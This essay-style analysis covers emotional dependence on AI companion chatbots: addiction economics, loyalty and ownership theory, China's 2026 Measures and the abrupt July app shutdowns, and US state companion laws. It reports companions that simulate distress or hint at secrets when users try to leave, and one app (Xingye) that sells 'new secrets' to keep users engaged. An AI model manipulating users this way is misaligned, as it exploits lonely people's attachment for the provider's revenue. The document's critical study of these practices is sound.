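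A company could distinguish dependent users from attached ones if it knew how they were doing before they signed up and after they left. Even then, the earlier measurement is only a substitute for how they would be doing now if they had never started. Suppose a widow starts using a companion in the worst month of her grief, when her wellbeing score is 30. Her score reaches 65 while she uses it and drops to 50 when it shuts down, so she seems to have gained 20 points. But if she would have recovered to 60 on her own, she has lost 10. Nobody can observe how she would have done without the companion, so detecting that loss requires a comparison with similar people who never used one.

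### Why leaving can get harder with use

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) gives an economic model of how someone could get into B's position. In the model, a person's wellbeing depends on both their current and past consumption of something. Past consumption builds up a stock, which fades at a steady rate once consumption stops. Most of the paper's examples are drugs, alcohol and cigarettes, but it also lists work, music, religion and "other people" among the things people get addicted to.

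In a harmful addiction, past use lowers a person's wellbeing at any given level of present use, which is a form of tolerance, and raises the value of using more now. B meets both conditions if his first days with the system looked like the top row here.

| | Without the system | With the system | What the system adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B as a new user | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| B as an established user | 35 | 55 | 20 |

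The established user is worse off in both situations, yet the system adds more to his day than it did at the start.

If *u* is wellbeing, *c* is present use and *S* is the stock of past use, the conditions are ∂*u*/∂*S* < 0 and ∂²*u*/∂*c*∂*S* > 0. They don't quite guarantee addiction, which Becker and Murphy define as using more later because of using more now. A person who looks ahead also counts the future harm of each further hour, and this harm mounts as the stock grows. In the simplest version of the model, use feeds on itself only if

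(*σ* + 2*δ*) × *a* > *b*,

where *σ* is how heavily the person discounts the future, *δ* is how fast the stock fades, *a* is how strongly past use raises the value of present use, and *b* is how quickly the harm from the stock accelerates. Impatient people are therefore more at risk.

Stress can also leave someone addicted, because the stock of past use that builds up during a stressful period remains after the stress ends. Becker and Murphy mention soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam. Most stopped after coming home, but many did not. Someone who turns to an AI companion during a divorce could likewise stop afterward or keep using it.

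Tolerance makes an addiction harmful in this model. In a beneficial addiction, such as jogging, the stock itself makes life better. A friendship can work this way, since ten years of shared history are good to have and make the next conversation more valuable. A growing need for someone therefore isn't evidence of damage by itself.

B's lost points may come back as the stock fades. If the loss shrinks by a fifth each month, it totals 15/0.2, or 75 points. He gains about 5 points a month while he uses the system, so he has to use it for roughly 15 months to be better off for having started. If the provider shuts it down after a year, he is worse off overall.

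Becker and Murphy assume that people foresee all this and plan for it. Critics objected that the model makes addicts look happy. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be unhappier still if someone took the addictive good away. On this view, B made a reasonable choice and others have little to object to. But B would have needed to know how leaving would feel, which depends partly on the system's replies, and the company can change those next month. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* contrasts their model with another economic account, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which people give the present extra weight and so make choices they would have rejected in advance. If that describes B, his decision to keep using the system is weaker evidence that it is good for him.

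The evidence so far doesn't show that companion apps meet both conditions. In the four-week trial, many people liked their chatbot less while growing sadder about losing it, but its warmth had no detectable effect on their wellbeing.

### What a good attachment leaves behind

The secure base is the most useful of the four markers of attachment for telling a healthy bond from a damaging one, because it concerns what a person does away from the attachment figure.

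Suppose user C also goes from 50 to 70 with a companion, but part of her gain comes from two friends she made after rehearsing conversations with it. When she leaves, she drops only to 58. She misses the companion but is still 8 points better off than if she had never used it. A good attachment can make leaving less harmful by giving the person other things to rely on.

There are some early signs that AI companions can help people connect with others. In a six-week study that De Freitas cites, students with a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university. The comparison group had no app, however, so the study can't show whether an AI helped more than other support would have. In a survey he mentions, 18% of American teenagers said they used companions to practise social interactions, though practising is not the same as going out and meeting someone.

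When an attachment figure responds unpredictably, people may become anxious about the relationship and keep seeking reassurance, which psychologists call hyperactivation. An AI companion that acts affectionate one day and hurt the next gives its user a reason to keep checking on it. This checking would raise engagement, even though the user spends that time worrying.

### Loyalty and the possibility of leaving

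John Kleinig's *Loyalty* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes loyalty as a disposition to persist in a relationship that one values for its own sake, even when persisting requires sacrifice. His example is a friend who gets up at two in the morning to fetch someone whose car has broken down. Staying is evidence of loyalty when it requires this kind of sacrifice, whereas difficulty in leaving is evidence of dependency. A customer who keeps paying because she dreads the goodbye gives no evidence of loyalty, although companies like to call returning customers loyal.

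The philosopher George Fletcher argues that loyalty requires temptation, and that a loyal person is one who would turn down a rival. Kleinig thinks this goes too far, because a friend can do a loyal favour when there is no rival. Both describe someone who could have acted otherwise. Fletcher says that a dog distracted by a burglar's steak hasn't betrayed its owner, because a dog's loyalty isn't the kind that can be betrayed. An AI trained so that it could never prefer to leave would be loyal only in the way a dog is.

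Someone may be loyal even when they aren't free to leave. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a locked room with someone he has longed to see. He wakes up and gladly stays. He can't leave, but it would be odd to deny that he wants to be there, and he may be loyal to the person with him. Loyalty requires that he would stay if the door were unlocked. But while it is locked, nobody can check whether he would, and he may not know himself.

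In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with a firm or an institution can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty keeps them from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives complaints time to work. But complaints work better when the people making them might leave, so an organisation that can make leaving very hard can ignore its members. If a provider knows that user B can't bear to leave, it has little reason to read his emails after a bad update, even though they may be angrier than user A's.

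Loyalty can also end. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kleinig compares two wives of unfaithful husbands, one who thinks the marriage can be repaired and one for whom it is over. He doesn't say that either is wrong, but each has to be able to ask whether her husband still deserves her loyalty. He calls servility a corruption of loyalty for a similar reason, because a loyal person can still criticise and oppose. An AI companion that expresses distress when a user voices doubts makes it harder for the user to ask whether it still deserves their loyalty.

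Simon Keller, a philosopher who is more suspicious of loyalty than Kleinig, argues that people who are loyal to something they never chose, such as their country, tend to show bad faith by dismissing evidence against it to protect the bond. Kleinig answers that unchosen loyalties may be harder to question, but that we can still question them, just as we can question a friendship. Keller's argument doesn't apply directly to companion apps, because people choose to install them. But it does suggest that a user's defence of her companion is weak evidence when she has a bond to protect.

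A user is usually loyal to the companion, but she pays the company. If the company raises its price or starts selling her data, she can't switch to a competitor in protest without giving up the companion.

### Owning a product and having a hold on a person

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré divided ownership into eleven parts, or "incidents," in a 1961 essay. They include the rights to possess a thing, use it, manage it, earn income from it, and sell or destroy it, and a prohibition on harmful use. Different people can hold different incidents, as when a landlord owns a flat and a tenant lives in it.

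Treating ownership as a set of incidents helps when people argue about who owns a companion, because they may mean the product, the chat data or the persona. The provider usually holds nearly all the incidents of ownership in the product, meaning the app and the model it runs on. Ownership of the chat data is more divided, since the provider stores it but the user may be entitled to copy or delete it. The persona is harder still to assign, since a user may have written the character's biography, a publisher may own the novel it comes from, and the provider's model supplies the voice.

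None of these rights is a right over the user, but if she is attached to the product, a right over it also brings power over her. The right to destroy software is usually unremarkable, but it gives the owner power over a user whose companion exists only in that software. Honoré's prohibition on harmful use suggests that ownership doesn't fully answer complaints about such power, just as owning a car doesn't entitle people to do whatever they like with it.

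Ownership and dependency can also be completely separate. Someone who runs an open-weight companion on her own laptop controls the software, the data and the persona, but may still be unable to cope if she stops using it, even though no company can exploit her dependence. Similarly, someone could own an AI, and keep or sell it, without the AI having to suffer when they part.

The two are easily confused when a business is sold. When a dentist sells her practice, part of the price is for goodwill, the expectation that patients will keep coming. People accept this because the patients can switch dentists without harming their teeth. The buyer of a companion app also pays for goodwill, but some of it may come from users in B's position. Retention figures don't distinguish B, who stays because he dreads leaving, from A, who stays because she enjoys the app, so the buyer would pay as much for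 one as for the other.

### Five tests and four hard cases

These distinctions suggest several ways to tell whether a dependence is objectionable.

| Test | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Does leaving make the person worse off than if they had never started? |
| Purpose | Does the thing that makes leaving costly serve the user, or does it only keep them? |
| Reflection | Would the person endorse their reliance if they thought about it with the facts in front of them? |
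| Outside ties | Does the design support the person's other relationships and activities, or discourage them? |
| Exit | Can the person leave without pressure, deception or a needless penalty? |

Each of them gives a strange answer somewhere.

Suppose a woman has worn a prosthetic leg for ten years and has lost the knack of using crutches. If the leg breaks, she may be less mobile for a while than if she had never had it, which signals a possible problem under the baseline test. The leg passes the other tests because it worked better than crutches, she would choose it again, it gets her to work and to her friends, and she can take it off whenever she likes. But if the manufacturer gives the socket an odd shape so that no competitor's leg will fit, that shape fails the purpose test. It is there to retain her as a customer and does nothing for her walking, whereas her lost skill with crutches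 is a side effect of using a better leg. We therefore have to apply the purpose test to each feature separately, because a verdict on the whole product would miss this difference.

Bereavement is a harder case for the baseline test, because a man whose wife dies after forty years together may never fully recover. Counting the whole relationship, not just the years after her death, is fairer. If his well-being was 80 instead of 60 for forty years and then 45 for ten, he gained 800 points and lost 150. But this kind of total could also excuse a company that gave its users several good years and then a needlessly cruel ending, so it can't replace comparing the actual ending with a better one.

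Grief also complicates the purpose test. If separation distress evolved for protection, as Bowlby thought, then this pain does in a sense exist for retention. But staying close protects the child, whereas a companion that simulates hurt at a farewell protects the company's revenue by making the user reluctant to leave.

A pension that vests late meets the definition of engineered dependency if the employer chose the rule to keep staff, but hardly anyone minds it. Suppose an employer pays $5,000 a year into a pension that an employee keeps only if she stays for five years. If she leaves after four, she forfeits $20,000. But she knew this when she signed, and she has been paid for her work in the meantime, so leaving early needn't make her worse off than if she had never taken the job. After five years, she can leave without forfeiting anything. In some companion apps, by contrast, a user's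 level keeps rising, nobody tells her at the start what it will be like to lose it, and there is no date after which she can leave and keep it.

So a design can meet the definition without being wrong. The pension was acceptable because its cost was known, limited and temporary, and because it took away only a benefit.

The contented heavy user is the most difficult case. A woman might talk to her AI companion for four hours every evening, do her job well, see few people, and say she would choose the same life again. The baseline test gives no result until she leaves, and she doesn't plan to. The exit test shows no obstacle, but she has never tried to leave. Under the outside-ties test, seeing few people is a possible sign of dependency, but she may have seen few people before she had the companion. Since none of these tests settles whether she is dependent, the only evidence left is her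 own opinion.

Anthropic applies a version of the reflection test. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, says that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and it is fine to just give it to them. It is different if they have said they want to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The document also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not out of compulsion.

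This handles the cases of the prosthesis and the marriage well, and it allows for people whose idea of a good life is unusual. It also states what Anthropic wants, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to it.

We can ask a person for her actual opinion, but somebody has to guess what she would think on reflection, and in practice that will be the model or the company that trained it. The heavy user's actual opinion has problems too, because she formed it during thousands of hours with a companion that may have been praising her choices. If we asked her during a week without it, she might want it back only because she was in distress. It would be fairer to tell her what she probably doesn't know, for instance that the company picks replies partly for how long they keep her talking, and to ask again a month or two after a break. If she still said yes, it would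 be hard to tell her she was wrong.

### Is this paternalistic?

Many people will find these tests insulting. Nobody applies them to a man who spends every evening with his model trains. A housebound man who talks to a chatbot because nobody visits already knows that his social life is thin. If he is happier with the chatbot, calling his reliance a symptom adds shame to his loneliness, and making the chatbot colder takes away something he values without replacing it.

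A Virginia bill shows that the worry is realistic. The *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act*, introduced in January 2026, would require operators of widely used chatbots to look for "emotional dependence" and take reasonable steps to reduce it. The definition covers anyone who relies on a chatbot as "a primary source of emotional support or social connection," and the listed signs include distress at the prospect of losing access. User A would show that sign as readily as user B, although leaving would do her no damage. The housebound man would meet the definition simply because he has no one else.

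The best reply is to test the product's design rather than the user. A rule against simulated distress at a farewell doesn't require anyone to decide who is too lonely, and the housebound man can still spend as long as he likes with the companion. He may gain the most from such a rule, because he has the fewest other people to turn to if things go wrong. The outside-ties test should likewise count against the companion if it discourages him from seeing people, but not merely because he has few friends.

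De Freitas proposes a similar test, in which regulators ask whether a feature supports the user or inhibits departure. Developers would keep the features that make an attachment secure, such as constant availability, validation and empathic replies, and remove guilt appeals, simulated distress and abrupt updates. This is a sensible place to start, but keeping validation carries a risk. In the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, validation made other people seem less satisfying, even though the chatbots never pleaded with users to stay.

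Even after this reply, the rule remains somewhat paternalistic. A user who enjoys a jealous, possessive character may want the kind of farewell the rule would forbid. The provider could let her opt in, as people choose to watch frightening films, but it would then have a strong incentive to make the setting easy to find.

### A duty of loyalty for providers

Lawyers, trustees and company directors owe a legal duty of loyalty, which forbids them to enrich themselves at the expense of the people who trust them. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2022) proposes that companies that collect personal data should owe their customers a similar duty.

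Richards and Hartzog distinguish loyalty to a person's wishes from loyalty to their best interests. A lawyer gives advice but must ultimately do what the client wants, even if it looks like a mistake, while a trustee can refuse to spend a teenager's inheritance on sports cars. Richards and Hartzog mostly want companies to act like the trustee, because few people understand the technology well enough to give useful instructions, and companies are good at manufacturing consent. They accept that this is partly paternalistic, writing that "every duty of loyalty has some measure of paternalism built into it."

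The duty would arise when a company invites trust, people make themselves vulnerable by what they reveal, the company controls what they experience online, and they trust it. Companion apps seem to meet these conditions as fully as any product.

Its central rule would forbid companies from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with users' best interests. Users could not waive this rule by clicking "I agree." The law could also presume that certain practices are disloyal unless the company proves otherwise. If it presumed that choosing replies to lengthen conversations was disloyal, Chai would have to show that its users benefit, and Slingshot would have to show that the retention it selects for makes Ash's users better. At present, outsiders have to tell user A from user B without the data to do so.

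Richards and Hartzog limit the duty of loyalty to what the user has exposed. A dating app would have to protect its users' interests in dating and in their data, but it wouldn't have to remind them to brush their teeth. This limit would narrow the duty less for companion products, because people tell them about their health, debts and marriages. A provider might therefore owe its users something close to general concern for their welfare, which few companies would know how to deliver and many users wouldn't want.

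A provider can also claim to be acting in a user's best interests when it makes leaving harder. Richards and Hartzog suggest that a loyal email service might keep deleted messages for a short time in case the customer regrets deleting them. A companion provider could give the same reason for delaying deletion when a user deletes her companion after a bad night. A week's delay might spare her a loss she didn't intend, but it would also give the provider a week to win her back. Under the purpose test, keeping a silent backup serves the user, while sending her messages from the companion during that week serves the provider.

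Richards and Hartzog (2024) later defined a narrower legal wrong in *Against Engagement*. Engagement is wrongful when a company uses an unfair, deceptive or abusive strategy of influence to increase people's participation online. The farewell that hints at a secret would be a good candidate, because it is meant to keep the user talking and there may be no secret. Four happy hours with an honest companion would not qualify. This rule is easier to apply than a general duty, but it would miss dependence that grows through thousands of pleasant, truthful messages.

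Critics say that a duty of loyalty is too vague for companies to follow. In *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, Hartzog and Richards (2022) answer that lawmakers should add specific rules on collection, personalisation, gatekeeping, influencing and mediation. A rule about farewells would fall under influencing. A duty to users could also conflict with the loyalty directors already owe to the corporation and its shareholders, who may profit from user B. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised doubts about how a related proposal would fit with other laws. Richards and Hartzog say that when duties conflict, the company should put first the people who trusted it and made themselves vulnerable to it, but a court would need a statute that sets this priority.

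Legislators have begun to borrow the phrase "duty of loyalty." Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, lists a 2025 North Carolina bill under that heading, and the Virginia General Assembly bill also uses the term. Oddly, the Virginia bill would require operators to reduce emotional dependence among users of any age, but its ban on features that put the operator's interests ahead of the user's protects only minors. Richards and Hartzog, by contrast, begin with the company's conflict of interest, which exists whether or not the user is lonely.

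## China's rules on human-like AI services

Since July 15, 2026, China has barred companies that offer AI companions from making users' dependence a goal of the service. The rule is part of the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued with four other government bodies on April 10. By July 15, three of China's biggest AI apps had withdrawn the features that let people create or chat with custom characters, and some users lost a companion they had talked to for two years.

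China has restricted children's gaming for years. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe the draft Measures as the first to apply the same anti-addiction methods to AI. They add that Chinese policy discussions often cite the American lawsuit over a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI character.

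*China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives a domestic reason for the rules. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over a fifth said they only wanted to chat with AI and had no wish to talk to people. This is worrying, but it doesn't show whether AI made these children less willing to talk to people or appealed to children who already found people difficult.

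### Which services the rules cover

The Measures apply to services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. This includes care, companionship and support by text, image, audio or video, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research fall outside the rules unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction.

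Under that condition, a product's label doesn't determine whether it is exempt. A maths tutor that only explains fractions is exempt, but one that also remembers that a pupil's parents are divorcing and asks her every evening how she is coping probably isn't. The Measures don't define "ongoing" by a number of days or messages.

While the regulator was revising the draft, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed a test for "emotional interaction," summarised by Singer and Sheehan. A conversation would count if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, this affects its replies, and it shows a "structured empathetic style." The test would regulate a behaviour rather than a type of product. But most good chatbots soften their tone when someone is upset, so a single such conversation could meet the test. The final scope is narrower than this test because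 the regulator added the word "ongoing."

### How the draft changed

The regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published its draft on December 27, 2025. The final text is stricter about children and looser about several other things.

| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction with a simulated personality | Ongoing emotional interaction only |
| Forbidden aims | Replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence as a "design goal" | The same aims as a "service goal" |
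| Detecting dependence | Providers assess users' emotions and how dependent they are | Providers must be able to warn of excessive dependence, and must act when they find it |
| Long use | After two hours, a reminder to pause | Every two hours, a reminder to watch the time |
| Leaving | Stop when the user asks, and don't obstruct them | The same, with an explicit ban on obstructing them by continuing the conversation |
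| Talk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; under 14, other services need a guardian's consent |
| Older people | No simulation of their relatives | Guidance, prominent warnings and prompt help |
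| Chat records | Users can delete them | Users can copy or delete them |

The change from "design goal" to "service goal" looks deliberate, because the drafters also replaced "design" with "deployment" in the list of stages at which a provider is responsible for safety. They may have wanted to regulate companies that run AI companions, but not every developer whose model is used in one. The new wording probably changes little for a company that both develops the model and runs the companion.

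Dropping the human takeover was sensible, because, as Jeremy Daum, a scholar whom Singer and Sheehan cite, had warned, a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Calling the family carries some of the same risk, since a person may have confided in a chatbot because they couldn't confide in their family. The final text also adds major financial loss to the occasions for a call, and requires providers to collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details from users generally, where the draft required this only for minors and older people.

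The exit rule requires a provider to stop the service when a user asks to leave through the screen, by voice or with a keyword. It closely matches the research on farewells. A companion that responds to such a request by offering one more secret or pleading with the user is continuing the conversation to obstruct the exit. It is less clear whether "I think I'll log off now" counts as a request, and a provider could argue that it is only conversation.

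The rule for older people moved in the opposite direction. A widow may now use a companion that imitates her dead husband, and the Measures encourage companionship for the elderly as a use of the technology. De Freitas expects bereaved older people to be especially susceptible to a companion that seems to need them. But the draft's complete ban would also have taken away something many of them might find comforting, so the draft wasn't obviously better.

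### What the rules treat as dependence

The Measures do not define dependence. They address it through a company's purpose, its conduct, the user's symptoms and the time spent, each of which would require different evidence.

The ban on service goals in Article 10 concerns a provider's purpose. A regulator could look at what a company trains its model to do and which metrics it uses to decide whether to release a new version. A Chinese provider would find a public timeline like Chai's awkward to explain. But a company whose companion became clingy as a side effect of training could truthfully deny having had that goal.

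Article 8 prohibits catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. City-Yuwa translates this as a sequence in which flattery leads to dependence and relationships suffer. The wording in *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, could equally be a list of three separate wrongs. On City-Yuwa's reading, a company that made people dependent without harming their real relationships would not break this article.

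When a provider finds that a user tends toward excessive dependence, Article 18 requires it to show a pop-up or similar notice that the replies come from AI. The final text doesn't clearly require providers to check for dependence, so a provider that never checks may never have to show the notice.

Many dependent users also know that the relationship is virtual, just as Tamagotchi owners knew their pets weren't real, so the notice tells them nothing new. It may help users who begin to confuse the virtual relationship with a real one, the group that Liu Xiaochun, a law professor quoted by Xinhua, has in mind.

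Time is the easiest measure to check but the least informative. Someone who talks for five hours without a break should get two reminders, but someone who feels driven to open the app forty times a day, for ten minutes each time, gets none, despite spending longer on it.

Providers therefore know how to prove that a pop-up works, but not how to prove that they haven't induced dependence. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, considers this the hardest part of the Measures. She told Southern Metropolis Daily that there is no numerical standard for "inducing addiction" or for when a user's emotional state requires human help (南都N视频, *拟人化互动服务之变*, 2026).

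Providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator when they launch a service or add related features, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The required topics include hours of use, users' ages, complaints and the handling of crises, but not dependence. The draft rules would have covered dependence indirectly, by requiring providers to assess how they had carried out most of the rules.

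A company could offer real evidence by disclosing its training rewards, letting outsiders test how its characters respond to a few hundred farewells, and surveying former users some months after they left. The Measures require none of this, but a technical standard might. The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards had called for submissions on one by February 2026, according to Singer and Sheehan.

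### The July shutdowns

Tencent removed custom characters, which Chinese companies call "agents," from its assistant Yuanbao on June 30. On July 3, ByteDance told Doubao users that it would remove that assistant's agents on July 15, citing "product function adjustments." Alibaba announced a day later that Qwen would disable humanlike and user-created agents on July 10 and the rest by July 15, and that users would lose their settings and past conversations (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*).

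The Measures didn't order any of this. Companionship for adults is still legal, and ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which specialises in AI characters. According to Zhang Linghan, closing everything was safer because the platforms hosted too many agents to check one by one, and an agent built as a tool could gradually become a companion as it accumulated "emotional memory." Doubao alone had more than 8 million agents in May 2024, and its monthly users grew from 26 million that month to 382 million by June 2026.

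Some of the removed features were probably exempt, since they were also used for language learning and scenario-based writing, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an industry ministry institute, argued in a Science and Technology Daily interview that the rules add guardrails to custom agents rather than a brake (科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026)). That fairly describes the text of the rules, but their effect on people who used these three apps was much closer to a brake.

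A rule against dependence had led companies to cut users off from their AI companions, in some cases with less than a week's warning. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She never got to say goodbye and cried for days, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. Other users deleted the apps in protest, urged one another to phone the authorities, or uploaded their chat histories elsewhere to try to recreate a partner.

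Much of this suddenness was avoidable. The companies knew the deadline 96 days in advance, but Doubao waited 84 days to tell its users. It gave them three months, until October 15, to move their characters to Maoxiang, but the two apps' servers aren't connected and users doubted that the characters would be the same.

The government shares the blame, because the Measures include no transition for existing relationships with AI characters. They require advance notice when a service ends, or a prompt announcement if that is impossible, but set no minimum notice period. A clause that stopped new sign-ups but gave adults six more months with their existing characters would have avoided the worst of the harm.

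*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (Sixth Tone, 2026) describes a woman surnamed Chen whose case supports both sides of the argument. She built a Doubao agent from her ex-boyfriend's background, personality and recorded voice, and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted, which kept her from moving on, and she came to value the agent more than her memories of the man himself. The Measures are meant to prevent this kind of harm. But losing the agent did not end her dependence. She was overcome with grief, moved her data to Maoxiang, and paid for another copy of him on a third platform.

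### The apps that stayed open

Other users moved too. A Beijing Daily reporter testing companion apps for *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) found that rival companies had bought advertisements to attract people leaving Doubao and Qwen. One of the most popular destinations was Xingye, the Chinese sister app of Talkie. Talkie was one of the two most manipulative apps in De Freitas's audit of farewells.

After about ten exchanges with a new character on Xingye, the reporter saw a message saying that a file had been updated with "some new secrets," possibly about the user. Unlocking it cost 400 diamonds, or 4 yuan (about 60 cents). A record of the character's confession of love cost 200 diamonds. In the experiments on goodbyes, hinting that users would miss something kept them longest, and Xingye uses the same kind of hint to sell content. This may well be legal. The exit rule doesn't apply, because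 the user wasn't leaving. Article 8 forbids emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests, but a regulator would struggle to prove that about a single purchase of 4 yuan.

The reporter also found that the labels identifying characters as AI were in small grey type, almost invisible against the background. Many characters under the heading "romance" presented themselves as an older brother or guardian and cast the user as the weaker party.

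Age checks changed the most. The app MoMood suspended service in May. When it returned, it asked adults for their name, identity number and an emergency contact, and limited minors to agents for English practice or emotional guidance. EVE accepts only adults. Xingye blocks minors between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Some mainstream apps still didn't require real names, and teenagers were already telling each other online to use a parent's identity card.

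Enforcement has also concentrated on children and sexual content. The local regulator had EchoMe removed from app stores after journalists exposed its characters, and the app was still missing from them in late July. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) describes a four-month national campaign to protect minors online, whose targets include AI apps with harmful characters. A separate campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps by September, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The published examples included sites whose agents produced sexually explicit material, but none concerned emotional dependence.

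The fines are small. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), where no other law sets a penalty, a serious breach carries a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and one that harms someone's life or health carries a fine of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). Xingye and Talkie together took in $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, so the largest fine equals less than half a day of their combined revenue. The regulator can also order a company to stop the service, which companies have more reason to fear than the fines.

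### Protection, loneliness and surveillance

The best argument for the Measures is that they regulate what companies do. A provider that voluntarily stops selecting for long conversations may lose users to one that doesn't, and a rule that binds both reduces that risk. Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing, hopes the Measures will move companies away from maximising immersion and engagement. They also protect adults, since people can be lonely and attached at any age, and they apply without a user first having to suffer harm and prove it.

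*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with American state laws and argues that they differ in principle: the American approach leaves adults to decide what relationships to have with AI and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and treats AI's effect on their other relationships as a public concern.

Some users resent that second assumption. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that when she took her first job in Chengdu and had no friends her own age, she needed someone experienced and tolerant, "and AI did the work." A reminder to see more people would have been little use to her. She also repeated a common suspicion that the government wants women to stop talking to chatbots and have children. The Measures don't mention birth rates, and the suspicion isn't evidence of a motive,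 but it shows how paternalism looks to people who distrust the government's reasons.

Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, prefers better regulation of platforms to outright bans, and wants users to have ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters. This seems right for adults, because it would keep the exit rule and the ban on harmful goals and remove only the sudden endings, which protected nobody.

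Surveillance is harder to fix, because a provider can't respond to despair or dependence without examining what users write. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for unclear concepts and for relying on a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups. They want the Measures to consider users' mental condition as well. That would direct protection to the people who need it, including many adults under sixty, but companies would have to assess every user's mental health.

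False alarms would also be common on a large service. If a companion app had 10 million users and its detector wrongly reported one in 10,000 of them as suicidal each month, the company would needlessly alarm 1,000 families a month.

The articles that protect users' feelings also control what their companions may say. Article 8 begins by forbidding content that incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" (the official term for accounts of the past that undermine the Communist Party's) or goes against socialist core values, and training data must conform to those values too. China already imposed similar controls on generative AI, but they matter more here because people tell a companion things they tell nobody else. Providers may not pass conversations to third parties without consent unless the law provides otherwise, so people who use a companion because they can't speak freely to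 those around them have some reason to be careful with it too.

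## Companion chatbot laws in the United States and Europe

American and European lawmakers have begun to restrict chatbots that make people emotionally dependent, but mainly to protect children. China's ban on inducing dependence also covers adults. In the West, an adult whose companion chatbot begs her to stay usually has to rely on general consumer law, which long predates these products.

### Disclosure and crisis protocols

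New York's first companion law took effect on November 5, 2025. It covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Providers must tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation. Providers must also have a protocol for recognising talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services.

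California's SB 243 took effect next, on January 1, 2026. It also requires a crisis protocol, but providers must tell adults that the companion is an AI only if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. Providers must always tell users they know to be minors, and must remind them every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

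Neither law restricts how a companion may respond when a user says goodbye. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use the app more, but legislators removed that part. The remaining provisions do little about guilt, since people can feel bad about leaving a companion even when they know it is software.

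By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

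### State laws on manipulative design

Ten of the twelve laws, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, add duties toward minors. The details vary, but these duties generally require providers to take "reasonable measures" against emotional manipulation, dependency, and techniques that maximise engagement, such as points and rewards.

Washington's law, HB 2225, most closely matches the behavior studied in the research on farewells. From January 1, 2027, providers must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors. The law's examples include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete the account. They also include excessive praise meant to foster attachment, and requests for purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going.

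Connecticut's test is stricter than Washington's. As Tobey and colleagues explain, a provider may not offer a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Almost any language model can write a clingy goodbye if a user sets up a story that calls for one, so a provider could fail this test despite taking sensible precautions that would probably be enough in Washington.

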